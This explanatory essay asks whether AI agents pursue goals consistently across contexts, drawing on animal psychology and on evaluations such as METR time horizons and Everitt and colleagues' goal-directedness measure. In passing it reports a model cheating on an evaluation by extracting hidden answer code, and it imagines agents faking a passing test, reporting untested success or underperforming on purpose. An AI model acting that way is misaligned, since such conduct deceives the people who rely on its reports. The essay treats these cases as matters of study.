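# Whether AI systems behave more consistently across contexts as capability and long-horizon reinforcement learning grow

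## What are the two ways of predicting what an AI system will do?

Cross-context consistency is the degree to which an AI system works toward the same outcome in different situations, changing its actions as each situation requires. Researchers care about it because people often say that AI systems "want" things, which helps predict a system's behavior only if the system is consistent in this way. These systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained on a vast amount of writing and produce text piece by piece. Developers now also train these models to work as agents. An agent reads a task, sends a command to a tool (such as a file editor, a browser or a program that runs code), reads the result and sends another command, sometimes for hundreds of steps.

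Nobody can test an agent in every situation it will meet, so anyone who relies on one has to guess how it will behave in new ones. There are two broad ways to make the guess. Goal attribution means predicting a system's behavior by assuming that it acts so as to bring about some end. The data-similarity account means predicting its behavior from what the training data showed, or what the developers rewarded, in the training situations most like the one at hand. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe crude versions of both as common views of AI assistants: that they are rigid systems which match inputs to training data, and that they are alien creatures with learned goals. (They themselves prefer to think of the assistant as a character that the model has learned to play, which complicates the contrast.)

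### A coding agent without its test tool

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a function that sometimes gets the cents wrong when it calculates refunds. In training, the agent repeatedly read code, edited it, ran the project's tests with a standard command, and reported back once the tests passed. This time the command is missing from the machine, so the agent gets an error message when it tries to run the tests.

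A forecaster who uses goal attribution starts by assuming the agent has a goal, such as making the refund function work. If the tests can't run because a tool is missing, the agent could install the tool. If the machine has no internet connection, it could write a short script that runs the function on a few amounts and checks the arithmetic. Failing that, it could reread the code and tell the user that no test has confirmed the fix. The forecaster can't predict which of these will happen without knowing more about the machine, but can rule out some behaviors. An agent that acts to produce a working function won't repeat the same failing command twenty times or report that the tests passed.

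A forecaster who uses the data-similarity account asks instead which training situations looked most like this one. If tools were often missing in training and the agent earned reward when it installed them, it will probably install this one. If the tool was always there, the most similar training situations are the ordinary ones, where the agent made an edit, ran the test command and wrote a confident report. The forecaster should then expect something similar, such as the agent running the same command again or reporting success without having tested the edit.

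The two predictions often agree. An agent that installs the tool has done what both forecasters could have expected, especially since the web has many examples of programmers who meet this very error and install the package. Seeing the agent do it once therefore does little to show which way of predicting is right. The predictions differ only when the familiar routine and the assumed goal lead to different actions, which tends to happen in situations that training did not cover.

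The prediction also depends on which goal we attribute to the agent. An agent might aim to make the check pass whether or not the function works. Under normal conditions, nobody could tell from its behavior that this was its goal. But if the test command were missing, it might write a fake one that prints "all tests passed".

Both methods also require knowledge that outsiders usually lack. For goal attribution, a forecaster needs to know the agent's goal and have some idea of what it believes and can do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) presents beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. Observers can guess an animal's desires fairly safely (food, safety, mates), so they can infer from a dog's actions what it believes about an unattended plate. With language models, they are unsure of both the desires and the beliefs, and many combinations of the two would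 fit the same actions.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) makes a related point mathematically. Even if we assume that a system is competent and chooses the best available action, its past behavior only partly determines what it will do in a new environment, because we don't know its model of the world, and different models of the world make different actions best. In the refund case, an agent might sensibly skip the testing if it believes an automatic check will run after it submits, but not if it believes nothing will catch its mistakes. In both cases, it could be trying to produce a working function.

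Predicting behavior from similarity to training data requires the training record, which companies mostly keep private. It also requires a standard of similarity, which seems to be the harder problem. For example, a missing test tool could be compared to a missing file or to a project that never had tests. Someone who picks the comparison after seeing what the agent did can explain anything, and so can someone who picks the agent's goal afterwards. Either method is useful only when the forecaster commits to the comparison or goal in advance.

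### Why one end has to cover many situations

Attributing a goal to an AI system is useful because one assumption yields many predictions. A forecaster who assumes a single goal can predict how the agent will respond to a missing tool, a dead network connection, a misleading error message or a user who gives the wrong file name. This works only if the agent's behavior is consistent with that goal across those situations. If the forecaster has to say that the agent wanted a working function on Monday, to finish quickly on Tuesday and to please the user on Wednesday, then each situation needs its own goal, and the forecaster is just redescribing what happened.

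The idea that predictive success justifies talk of goals comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) traces it to his 1971 work on what he called intentional systems, whose behavior people can explain or predict by ascribing mental states to them. Dennett's standard example was a chess computer. Its opponent could in principle trace the circuits or study the program, but can predict its moves much better by assuming that it has the goal of winning and working out which move serves that goal. The same assumption applies to a vast number of positions, nearly all of which the programmers never saw.

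Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the stance makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. A forecaster can therefore adopt it without deciding whether a language model has a mind. This makes the stance easier to test, but it also raises the standard. If "the agent wants a working function" means only that this assumption predicts well, there is no other reason to keep the assumption when it predicts badly outside a few familiar settings.

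That risk is real with language models because they are so good at playing parts. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of a goal unintended by the developers), compares a model to an accomplished actor who can play a gangster or an autocrat convincingly, even when improvising in new situations. An audience can predict the gangster's next move by asking what a gangster would want, but this stops working when the actor switches to playing the autocrat.

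So an agent's success in a few similar tests is weak evidence that it is pursuing a goal. Repetition is weak evidence too, since an agent that keeps entering a command that doesn't work is behaving consistently, but no one would describe it as pursuing a goal.

### What each stage of training rewards

Language models go through several stages of training, and the stages reward quite different things.

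In pretraining, the first stage, a model sees the beginning of a document and is trained to give high probability to the text that comes next. Marks and colleagues point out that this takes more than memorizing phrases. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs some grasp of multiplication, and to continue a story about two colleagues competing for the same job, it needs some grasp of what each of them wants. But because the model is trained to predict the text, it does best by predicting weak moves when it sees a weak chess player's game. When it sees a programmer discover that a tool is missing, it does best by predicting whatever programmers tend to do next, which includes giving up and asking on a forum.

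Chat tuning then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers supply dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the model so that its replies better match human preferences. Marks and colleagues write that developers reinforce helpful, accurate and thoughtful responses and make inaccurate or harmful ones less likely. The reward depends on how good a reply seems to whoever judges it. A single reply is usually short, so a chat-tuned model gets little practice at recovering from repeated problems during a long task.

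Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scorer rates the attempts, and an optimization procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely in future. The tasks, such as math problems, have answers that a program can check. The model may write thousands of words of reasoning before giving its answer, but the score depends on the final answer, so a mistake in the reasoning doesn't lower the score if the model corrects it before giving its answer.

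Long-horizon reinforcement learning extends this to tasks that require many actions with tools. The model edits files, runs programs and reads their output in a computer environment, and its score depends largely on the environment's final state, such as whether the repaired software passes a set of hidden tests.

Rewards of this last kind arguably favor pursuing a goal flexibly. Suppose the training tasks vary, so that the test tool is sometimes present, sometimes missing and sometimes broken. A fixed routine earns reward only in the versions it fits. An AI system that checks what is available on the machine and chooses whatever route leads to a correct result earns reward in all of them, so optimization will strengthen that behavior.

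Longer tasks add to the pressure. Suppose something unexpected goes wrong at 2% of steps, and the fixed routine fails whenever this happens. The routine would succeed on about 36% of 50-step tasks and less than 2% of 200-step tasks. An agent that recovers from nine in ten of these surprises would succeed on about 90% of the 50-step tasks and about 67% of the 200-step tasks.

The argument has a gap, though, because reward alone does not determine whether a model learns to pursue working software in general or learns many separate fixes. Training strengthens whatever earned reward in the situations it contained. Separate fixes, such as installing a missing test command or looking for a local copy when the network is down, earn as much reward as the general pursuit if they cover every surprise that comes up in training.

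The range of training tasks also matters, and it is limited. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting on the evaluation nonprofit METR. According to that summary, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and math, where a program can check the solution, but developers find it harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction. A model could therefore become very resourceful at tasks with automatic checks without anyone learning much about its behavior elsewhere.

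### The time horizon, a measure of ability

METR produces the best-known measure of progress on long tasks, the 50% time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and uses those times to rate the tasks' difficulty. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take this estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite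 has few tasks long enough to challenge such a model. The estimate is also close to the longest horizon the suite can usefully measure. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Newsroom America reports that METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models still lagged on work that called for judgment, and METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

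The same multiple on this scale can also represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for the systems than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

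None of this measures a system's goals. The time horizon indirectly measures capability, meaning what a system can do when it uses its skills fully, since a model might fail a task because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't use the skill it has. For this reason, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) argues that task performance is better evidence of capability than of goal pursuit.

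The growth in time horizons is still suggestive. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes it mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, and an agent would need to adapt to its mistakes to pursue a goal flexibly. But most of the tasks in METR's suite are self-contained and can be scored by a program, which also makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, so someone who holds the data-similarity account would have expected gains on them too.

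A high score also doesn't show what goal a model was pursuing. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends heavily on how it counts such runs. A forecaster who assumed the model would try to solve each task as its author intended would have predicted those runs wrongly, while one who assumed it would try to score well might have done better, at least on these tasks.

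The first question is whether consistency across contexts rises as models become more capable and as developers add reasoning training and long-horizon reinforcement learning. The second is which of the two accounts such a rise would support. When an agent copes with a missing test tool, a dead network and a misleading error message, a single goal may explain all three responses, or its training may have included all three problems.

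## What kind of consistency does attributing a goal require?

Long before language models existed, psychologists wanted to distinguish behavior directed at a goal from behavior that just happens to produce a result. They changed the circumstances and observed what stayed the same.

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared Romeo with iron filings. The filings fly straight to a magnet, and Romeo goes straight to Juliet. But if a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it forever and never go around it, whereas Romeo will climb a wall that separates him from Juliet or find another way to her. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog at the bottom of a pail of water. Both rise, but under an upturned jar the bubbles stay trapped at the top, while the frog swims back down and searches until it gets out under the rim.

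James concluded that changing the conditions changes where filings and bubbles end up, but changes only what an intelligent agent does to reach its end. The first part of this idea is end-invariance, which means that a system reaches or seeks the same outcome when circumstances change. The second is means-variability, which means that its actions change with the circumstances, as the outcome requires. Cross-context consistency requires both, across situations that differ by more than random sampling. Random sampling is the chance involved in a language model's choice of words, which makes two runs of the same task differ.

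The words "as the outcome requires" matter because the same action can count for a goal in one situation and against it in another. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), a developmental psychology paper, describes an explanation by goals as relating a behavior to a future state and to the facts that make the behavior a sensible way to bring that state about. If the gate is locked, climbing the wall suggests that Romeo wants to reach Juliet, but if the gate is open, he may be climbing to show off.

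The psychologist Fritz Heider, in *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), called this pattern equifinality and treated it as the mark of intentional action. Someone can escape falling rocks by stepping behind a tree, because the rocks won't change course, but an attacker with a rock will walk around the tree.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel described goal-directed systems in terms of plasticity and persistence. A plastic system can reach its goal from different starting points or by different routes, and a persistent one keeps seeking it after a setback. Nagel also required that the disturbance and the correction be able to vary independently. This excludes cases like a marble in a bowl, which always rolls back to the bottom, because pushing the marble up the side automatically creates the force that returns it.

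### How flexible do the means have to be?

The American psychologist Edward Tolman, in *Instinct and Purpose* (1920), tried to define purpose using only what an outside observer could see. One of his examples was a hungry kitten that Edward Thorndike had shut in a cage with food outside. The kitten squeezed, clawed and bit at everything for eight or ten minutes until it happened to trip the latch, then went out and ate. Each movement looked haphazard, but Tolman located the purpose in the whole sequence. In his account, hunger made the kitten ready to perform a group of acts, and it kept varying them until one led to its hunger being removed.

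This standard is easy to meet, because the kitten's movements don't have to suit the cage, so long as they keep coming until one works. A coding agent that entered commands at random and stopped once a test ran would also qualify. Tolman accepted such a weak standard in 1920, arguing that the kitten's behavior would be purposive even if the kitten never learned to escape faster. He later added a requirement. According to Francis Irwin's review of Tolman's 1932 book *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*, Tolman defined purpose by persistence together with "docility", or teachableness.

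Rats in Tolman's laboratory showed a more impressive kind of flexibility than the kitten. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, a chapter on the history of the subject, describes how Tolman's student D. A. Macfarlane taught rats to swim through a maze for food, then installed a raised floor so that they had to wade. If the rats had learned a series of swimming movements, they should have had to learn the maze again, but after one run to adjust they did as well as before. In a later experiment, researchers blocked a roundabout path that rats had learned and offered new paths leading in different directions. The rats most often chose one that led almost directly to where the food had been. David Carroll's *Purpose and Cognition* (2017) recounts Tolman's proposal that such animals had learned a map of their surroundings rather than a set of separate responses.

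The chapter also raises a problem for B. F. Skinner, who explained learned behavior by the rewards that had followed it. Skinner grouped actions by their effect, so every way of pressing a lever counted as the same behavior. The problem is to explain why rewarding a rat with food for pressing with its right paw should make it press with its left paw or its nose. Long-horizon reinforcement learning raises the same problem because it also rewards results.

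### Habit and the devaluation test

Habit can look just like goal pursuit while conditions stay the same. Tolman noticed that a baby's walking movements are irregular, while an adult's are so fixed that they amount to a single act, at least until the ground gets rough. He thought that the purpose behind the movements may fade or disappear as habit removes their variability.

One way to tell the two apart is to put an obstacle in the route. Another is to leave the route alone and make the outcome worthless. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson introduced a clean version of this outcome-devaluation test in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, they paired the pellets with injections that made the rats ill. They returned the rats to the lever and counted presses while delivering no pellets. The rats should now press less if they had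 been pressing to get pellets, but not if they had been pressing out of habit.

The final stage must withhold the pellets. If pressing still produced them, the rat could learn during the test that pressing brings something nasty, and even a habit would weaken. Without pellets, the rat can only combine two things it already knows, that the lever gives pellets and that pellets are now bad.

The rats did press less, but Adams found in 1982 that this depended on how much training they had received. Rats that had earned 100 pellets reduced their pressing after the devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 did not. So an action can be goal-directed early in training and become habitual, and less sensitive to its outcome, with more practice. Whether anything similar happens in language models is an open question, but this finding is a reason not to assume that more reward for success always produces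 more pursuit of success.

An older experiment shows how easily the test can go wrong. Ormrod (2008) describes an experiment in which Elliott gave rats bran mash, a favorite food, at the end of a maze, then replaced it with sunflower seeds on the tenth day. The rats slowed down after finding the seeds. The poorer reward may simply have weakened their running, so the slowdown doesn't show that they had been running to get the mash.

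### Other things that people call consistency

"Consistent" and "coherent" have several other meanings in research on language models, and a model can be consistent in any of these senses without pursuing the same goal in different circumstances.

One kind of consistency is cross-sample consistency, which means giving the same result when the same task is run again. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper published by Anthropic, uses a related idea, defining incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs. The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a rock is extremely coherent by this definition, and so is a broken model that gives the same answer to every question. Replying to the critique, a contributor to the paper conceded that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

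The reply distinguished this from whether the errors within a single run are correlated. Suppose the agent from the refund example misreads the amounts as whole dollars. It then writes a function that drops the cents, a test that expects no cents and a report that confirms the result. The errors agree because each step builds on the one before. In the next run, the agent might read the amounts correctly but confuse refunds with discounts, and produce a different set of matching errors. The two sets of errors don't serve a common goal.

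A model may also make the same choice however someone words the question. For example, it might say it would rather deliver a tested fix than a quick one in response to ten different wordings. That is some evidence about how it will answer an eleventh, but weaker evidence about what it will do when it has to fix real code and testing takes effort, because all ten questions presented the same situation and asked only for a statement.

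Transitivity is another kind of consistency. If a model with transitive preferences prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Suppose a model always ranks accuracy above speed and speed above cost when it works on software, but ranks cost above speed and speed above accuracy when it plans a trip. Each ranking is transitive, but anyone who took the first as the model's general goal would be wrong about the trip. A more detailed goal might cover both.

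An agent can also pursue a goal without acting consistently. If it reaches the same end by a different route each time, it will have low cross-sample consistency when researchers compare its actions, but high consistency when they compare only the final outcomes. A report that a model has become "more consistent" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers varied and what they compared.

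### Three agents in four situations

An invented example shows how one could measure the consistency that goal attribution needs. Suppose three agents each have to confirm that the refund function works, in four situations. In the first, the usual test command works. In the second, the command is missing, but the agent can install it. In the third, the command is missing and there is no internet connection, so the agent has to write its own test script. In the fourth, somebody has renamed the command, so the agent has to use the new name, which is in the project's notes. Exactly one of these four actions works in each situation, and each run allows one attempt.

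The repeater always enters the usual command. The flexible agent takes the action that fits the situation in nine runs out of ten, and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. The random agent picks each of the four actions with equal probability.

| Agent | Reaches the end | Same action in two runs of one situation | Same action in runs of two different situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeater | 25% | 100% | 100% |
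| Flexible | 90% | 81% | 6% |
| Random | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The last two columns give the chance that an agent takes the same action in two runs. When both runs are in the same situation and the flexible agent's actions match, it is nearly always because it took the fitting action both times, which has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9). When the runs are in different situations, the fitting actions differ, so its actions can match only if it goes wrong in at least one run. The chance of a match is then about 6%.

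The repeater has the most consistent actions, but it fails in three out of four situations. The random agent's behavior varies independently of the situation, as the equal figures in its last two columns show. Only the flexible agent has both a high success rate and actions that depend on the situation.

The success rate alone would not be enough to attribute a goal. If the usual command had worked in all four situations, the repeater would have reached the end every time, and its score would have shown only that the situations were too alike. The limit of one attempt also matters, because with unlimited attempts and a rule to stop on success, the random agent would behave like Thorndike's kitten and always reach the end, after four attempts on average.

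Even the flexible agent's record doesn't show that it was pursuing its assigned goal. To check, the experimenter can keep the four situations and change the assignment, for example by asking the agent to explain the bug to a colleague without running anything. If the assigned goal guides its behavior, the agent should stop looking for a way to test the function. Suppose two agents both scored 90% under the original assignment, and under the new one the first still looks for a way to run tests in 4% of runs and the second in 88%. The first agent's behavior follows the assignment. The second might have its own goal that involves tests, or a well-practiced fix for each kind of missing tool, and the experiment doesn't show which.

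Like the devaluation test, this control checks whether behavior changes when a result stops mattering. In both tests, the new behavior should appear on the first attempt, before any error message or correction could teach it.

### Does a thermostat have a goal?

One objection is that the criterion is too broad, because even a thermostat meets it. It keeps a room near 20 degrees on both mild and freezing days by varying what it does, turning the heater on when the room cools and off when it warms. It also satisfies Nagel's extra condition, since the outside temperature could fall without the heater coming on.

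The thermostat passes a weak version of the test, in which only the weather changes. But if someone leaves a window open, it runs the heater for longer. If the heater breaks, it keeps sending signals to it, and if someone holds a candle under its sensor, it leaves the heater off even as the room freezes. A person who wanted a warm room could handle all of these. Assuming a goal seems to predict a thermostat's behavior well within a narrow range of circumstances and badly outside it. Even within that range, the assumption adds little to the rule "on below 20, off above", which also predicts the failures. Irwin similarly objected to Tolman's willingness to call rats conscious, because nothing in the behavior Tolman described seemed to require the word.

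Reaching the same end by different routes is not enough to show that something has a goal. Clark Hull, in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937), quotes an analogy from the psychologist Albert Weiss. Nearly every raindrop eventually reaches the ocean, one by way of leaves and a stream, another underground, so one could say that reaching the ocean is its purpose. But the routes vary only because the ground pushes each drop in a different direction. A drop that lands in a basin with no outlet collects at the bottom, just as James's bubbles collect under the jar. A test that can tell this apart from pursuing a goal has to include situations where the only way to the end starts by leading away from it.

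Range comes in degrees, as James's account of experiments on frogs illustrates. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often wipe the knee with the left one. Some physiologists took this as proof of purpose in the spinal cord, because a trigger for the right leg would never move the left. James cited their argument without endorsing it.

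His next chapter suggests that this conclusion is too generous. A frog with only its spinal cord switches feet to remove acid, but stays on its back if someone turns it over. A frog that also keeps the lower parts of its brain will right itself, but slides off a tilting board. One that has lost only its cerebral hemispheres climbs the board and steers around obstacles. James warned that more careful experiments would make this picture less neat. Each frog has some behavior that looks purposive if one tests only that behavior, but frogs with more of their brain can cope with a wider range of disturbances.

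For AI agents, this suggests asking across what range of situations a goal predicts the agent's behavior, as well as whether the agent has the goal. An agent that gets past a missing command in twenty slightly different projects has shown consistent behavior across only a narrow range of situations.

### Can any behavior be made to fit a goal?

The other objection is that every agent passes if a goal can be arbitrarily complicated. The repeater always achieves its goal if that goal is to enter the usual command. The random agent's four choices fit the goal of taking exactly those actions in those situations. With four possible actions in each of four situations, there are 256 possible patterns of behavior, and we can write a goal to fit each one.

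The reply is that such goals are only lists of what the agent did. Each new observation makes the list longer, while the goal "confirm that the function works" stays the same length. If the agent chooses among four actions in each situation, recording each choice takes two bits, so the list needs 8 bits for four situations and 200 bits for a hundred. The list also can't be used to predict what the agent will do in the next situation.

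A forecaster can test this by writing down a goal after the first four situations, then using it to predict the system's action in ten new ones. If each new situation allows four actions and only one fits the goal, someone guessing at random would get all ten right about once in a million attempts. Some formal measures of goal-directedness similarly compare a goal's predictions with random guessing.

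Simplicity also has a weakness, because it depends on the vocabulary used to describe the goal. "A working function" is a short phrase only because its readers know a lot about software. Someone could invent a single word for "enters the usual command on weekdays and gives up at weekends" and claim to have found a very simple goal. The forecaster therefore has to choose the vocabulary before looking at the behavior.

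A goal can also be so vague that no behavior would count as evidence against it. Tolman held that the ultimate purpose of behavior is always to reach a state of bodily quiet or escape a disturbance. Irwin doubted this because eating quiets one part of the gut but sets others to work, and he suggested self-maintenance instead. But almost anything an animal does could be described as self-maintenance, so eating fits this broader goal partly because the goal rules out less.

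A simple goal must also fit something's behavior across a wide range of circumstances before we can attribute the goal to it. Staying in a particular place is a very simple goal, and it fits a rock's behavior perfectly until someone moves the rock. The rock then stays in the new place and does not return to the old one.

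## How can pursuit of a goal be measured apart from the ability to reach it?

A success rate, like METR's time horizon, depends on both what a model can do and how hard it tries. Two agents get the same score if both fail to confirm that the refund function works, one because it can't use the programming language and the other because it doesn't make the effort to write a test script.

The same problem affects comparisons between older and newer models. If a newer model gets past more obstacles, it may be more inclined to keep working toward the assigned goal, or it may just be better at programming. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to estimate what each model could have achieved.

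### Comparing a model with its own best

Everitt's group, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a measure around such an estimate. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they calculate it as

GD = (actual return − random return) / (attainable return − random return)

The return is the score on the task. The random return is the average score of an agent that chooses its actions at random, and the attainable return is the best average score that an agent with this model's capabilities could get.

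Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks, and the return is the tower's height in centimeters. Random choices give 12 on average, the model could attain 18, and its towers average 16. Then GD = (16 − 12) / (18 − 12) = 0.67, so the model achieved two thirds of the improvement over chance that it was capable of. A less capable model that could attain only 15, and did average 15, would get a GD of 1 despite building shorter towers. A negative GD means the model did worse than chance, and a GD above 1 means the researchers underestimated the model's capabilities.

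This measurement depends on the attainable return, which nobody can observe directly. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by splitting a task into parts, testing the model on each part alone, and simulating how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it did alone.

Their tasks take place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In the information-gathering task, a model must build the tallest possible two-block tower without knowing the blocks' heights. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers told the models that repeated measurements would improve their estimates.

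In the matching subtask, the model estimates the height of just one block, and the researchers record how far off it is. The simulation then applies errors drawn from this record to the full task. Suppose the blocks are really 9.0, 8.0 and 7.6 cm high, and the errors drawn are −0.2, −0.3 and +0.4 cm. The estimates become 8.8, 7.7 and 8.0 cm, so a model relying on them would stack the first and third blocks, for a tower of 16.6 cm instead of the possible 17.0 cm. The average over 10,000 such simulations is the attainable return.

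Another task, called cognitive effort, gives the model the heights and asks for two towers as close in height as possible. The subtasks test how many arrangements the model can think of, how accurately it adds up their heights, and whether it picks the best from a list. A plan-and-execute version also makes the model build the towers one move at a time. The environment has a 20% chance of replacing the model's action with a random one and a 20% chance of adding an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to its own reply. The last task combines all of this with unknown heights.

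The random actions test something close to means-variability. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash tried to pick up block a but ended up holding block b, so it put b down and picked up a. Later, when distracted with an encyclopedia passage about language models, it praised the explanation and declared its task complete, even though it had put one block on the wrong tower.

### Most models did less than they could

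Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They also seemed to fall slightly short on the information-gathering and combined tasks, but the gap was too small for the researchers to be certain.

The models fell short largely because they measured too little. Every model measured each block significantly fewer times when it needed the heights for a larger task than when its only task was to estimate a height. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure them again, and then built a suboptimal tower without doing so.

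GD differs from task success. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the only task, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, which lowered their GD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't complete the combined task perfectly either, but their GD was very high because they did about as well as expected from their subtask scores.

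A longer task also means a longer text for the model to keep track of, which can itself make a model perform worse. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organize the same work themselves, so the length of the text doesn't fully explain the shortfall. (Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.)

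Adding "Really go for it" to the instructions improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance on the information-gathering task, and telling the model that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse. Both effects were clearest with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model remained far from its estimated attainable performance, which is a bit surprising given its high overall scores.

No one seems to have directly replicated the study, but later work found a similar asymmetry between encouragement and discouragement. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) added short messages to varied tasks for five models. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference reliably reduced its effort and performance, as rated by another language model. Encouragement, including the promise of a $1,000 reward, didn't uniformly help. The experiment didn't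 estimate what the models could have achieved. Its discouraging message also said there was no point in trying hard, so a model that wrote less may have been following that suggestion.

### What the ratio can hide

The ratio assumes that a model does its best on the subtasks. If it also makes a half-hearted effort on them, the estimate of its attainable return will be too low and its GD too high. For example, if the model that could build 18 cm towers but averages 16 is equally careless when it measures single blocks, the simulation might put its attainable return at 16, which gives a GD of 1. Everitt and colleagues argue that short subtasks demand less goal-directedness than long tasks do. This seems plausible for a task like measuring a block, but the argument would fail for a model that deliberately underperformed on both the subtasks and the full task.

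The researchers also dropped runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This happened occasionally with the smaller models and rarely with the larger ones. In some of those runs, the model may have lost track of the goal. If so, leaving them out would make the smaller models look better at pursuing the goal than they were.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model rather than of the task. This is some evidence for consistency, but over a narrow range, since all the tasks involve stacking blocks. The researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks across tens of domains.

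*GDM paper*, a short critique, objects that the measure is already close to its ceiling. It puts Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. If so, these tasks leave little room to measure whether a later model is more goal-directed than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The critique also notes that the method works only when a task splits cleanly into parts whose scores predict the score on the whole. Fixing a bug in a large program rarely splits up that way.

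For the question of reasoning training, the most important gap is that the published results leave out reasoning models. The researchers tried some, but these models often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, which made systematic testing difficult. We therefore can't tell from the study whether reasoning training makes models more goal-directed. The study also didn't compare training methods.

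### The falling tower

Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence more directly. They asked models to stack 15 blocks into one tower. When the tower reached a preset height, the environment knocked it down. A message then told the model that strong winds had caused the fall and that it could stop or start over.

In one run, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo stopped after its tower fell at five blocks, because it judged that the wind might make the tower impossible to build. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro's tower fell at eleven blocks, and the model wrote that it was determined to finish and rebuilt the tower to the full fifteen. The test ranked the models in broadly the same order as GD did, except among the Gemini models.

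Every model in the test can stack blocks, so a model that gives up probably doesn't lack the skill. But the result also depends on what the model believes about the wind. If another attempt were bound to fail, even an agent that cared a great deal about the tower would be sensible to stop. Starting over also requires no new method, because the same moves work the second time, so the test measures persistence but not means-variability.

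More persistence isn't always better, either. In an experiment in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), participants fill nets and can abandon their current goal for a better one. People tend to stay with a goal long after it has stopped being the best option. GPT-5 had an even stronger bias toward staying and filled fewer nets on average than people did, although it chose as well as they did when it switched.

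Counting how often a model measures a block has a similar weakness. More measurements may show diligence, but weaker models sometimes got stuck in loops and repeated the same command. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that habit can't be told apart from deliberate effort by the count alone.

### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

A different approach goes back to Dennett's idea that attributing a goal is justified when it helps predict behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming a particular goal than by guessing at random.

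The observer first writes the goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and then needs to predict what an agent with that goal would do. Because an agent can pursue a goal imperfectly, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence. For each level, they use the most random, or maximum-entropy, behavior that achieves it, so that they assume nothing beyond the goal and the competence.

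For a single decision, the resulting model gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes nearly certain. The score uses whichever β predicts the agent best:

MEG = max over β of the average of [log p(action) − log(1/n)]

Here p(action) is the probability the model assigned to the action the agent took, and n is the number of available actions. For a series of decisions, the terms are added.

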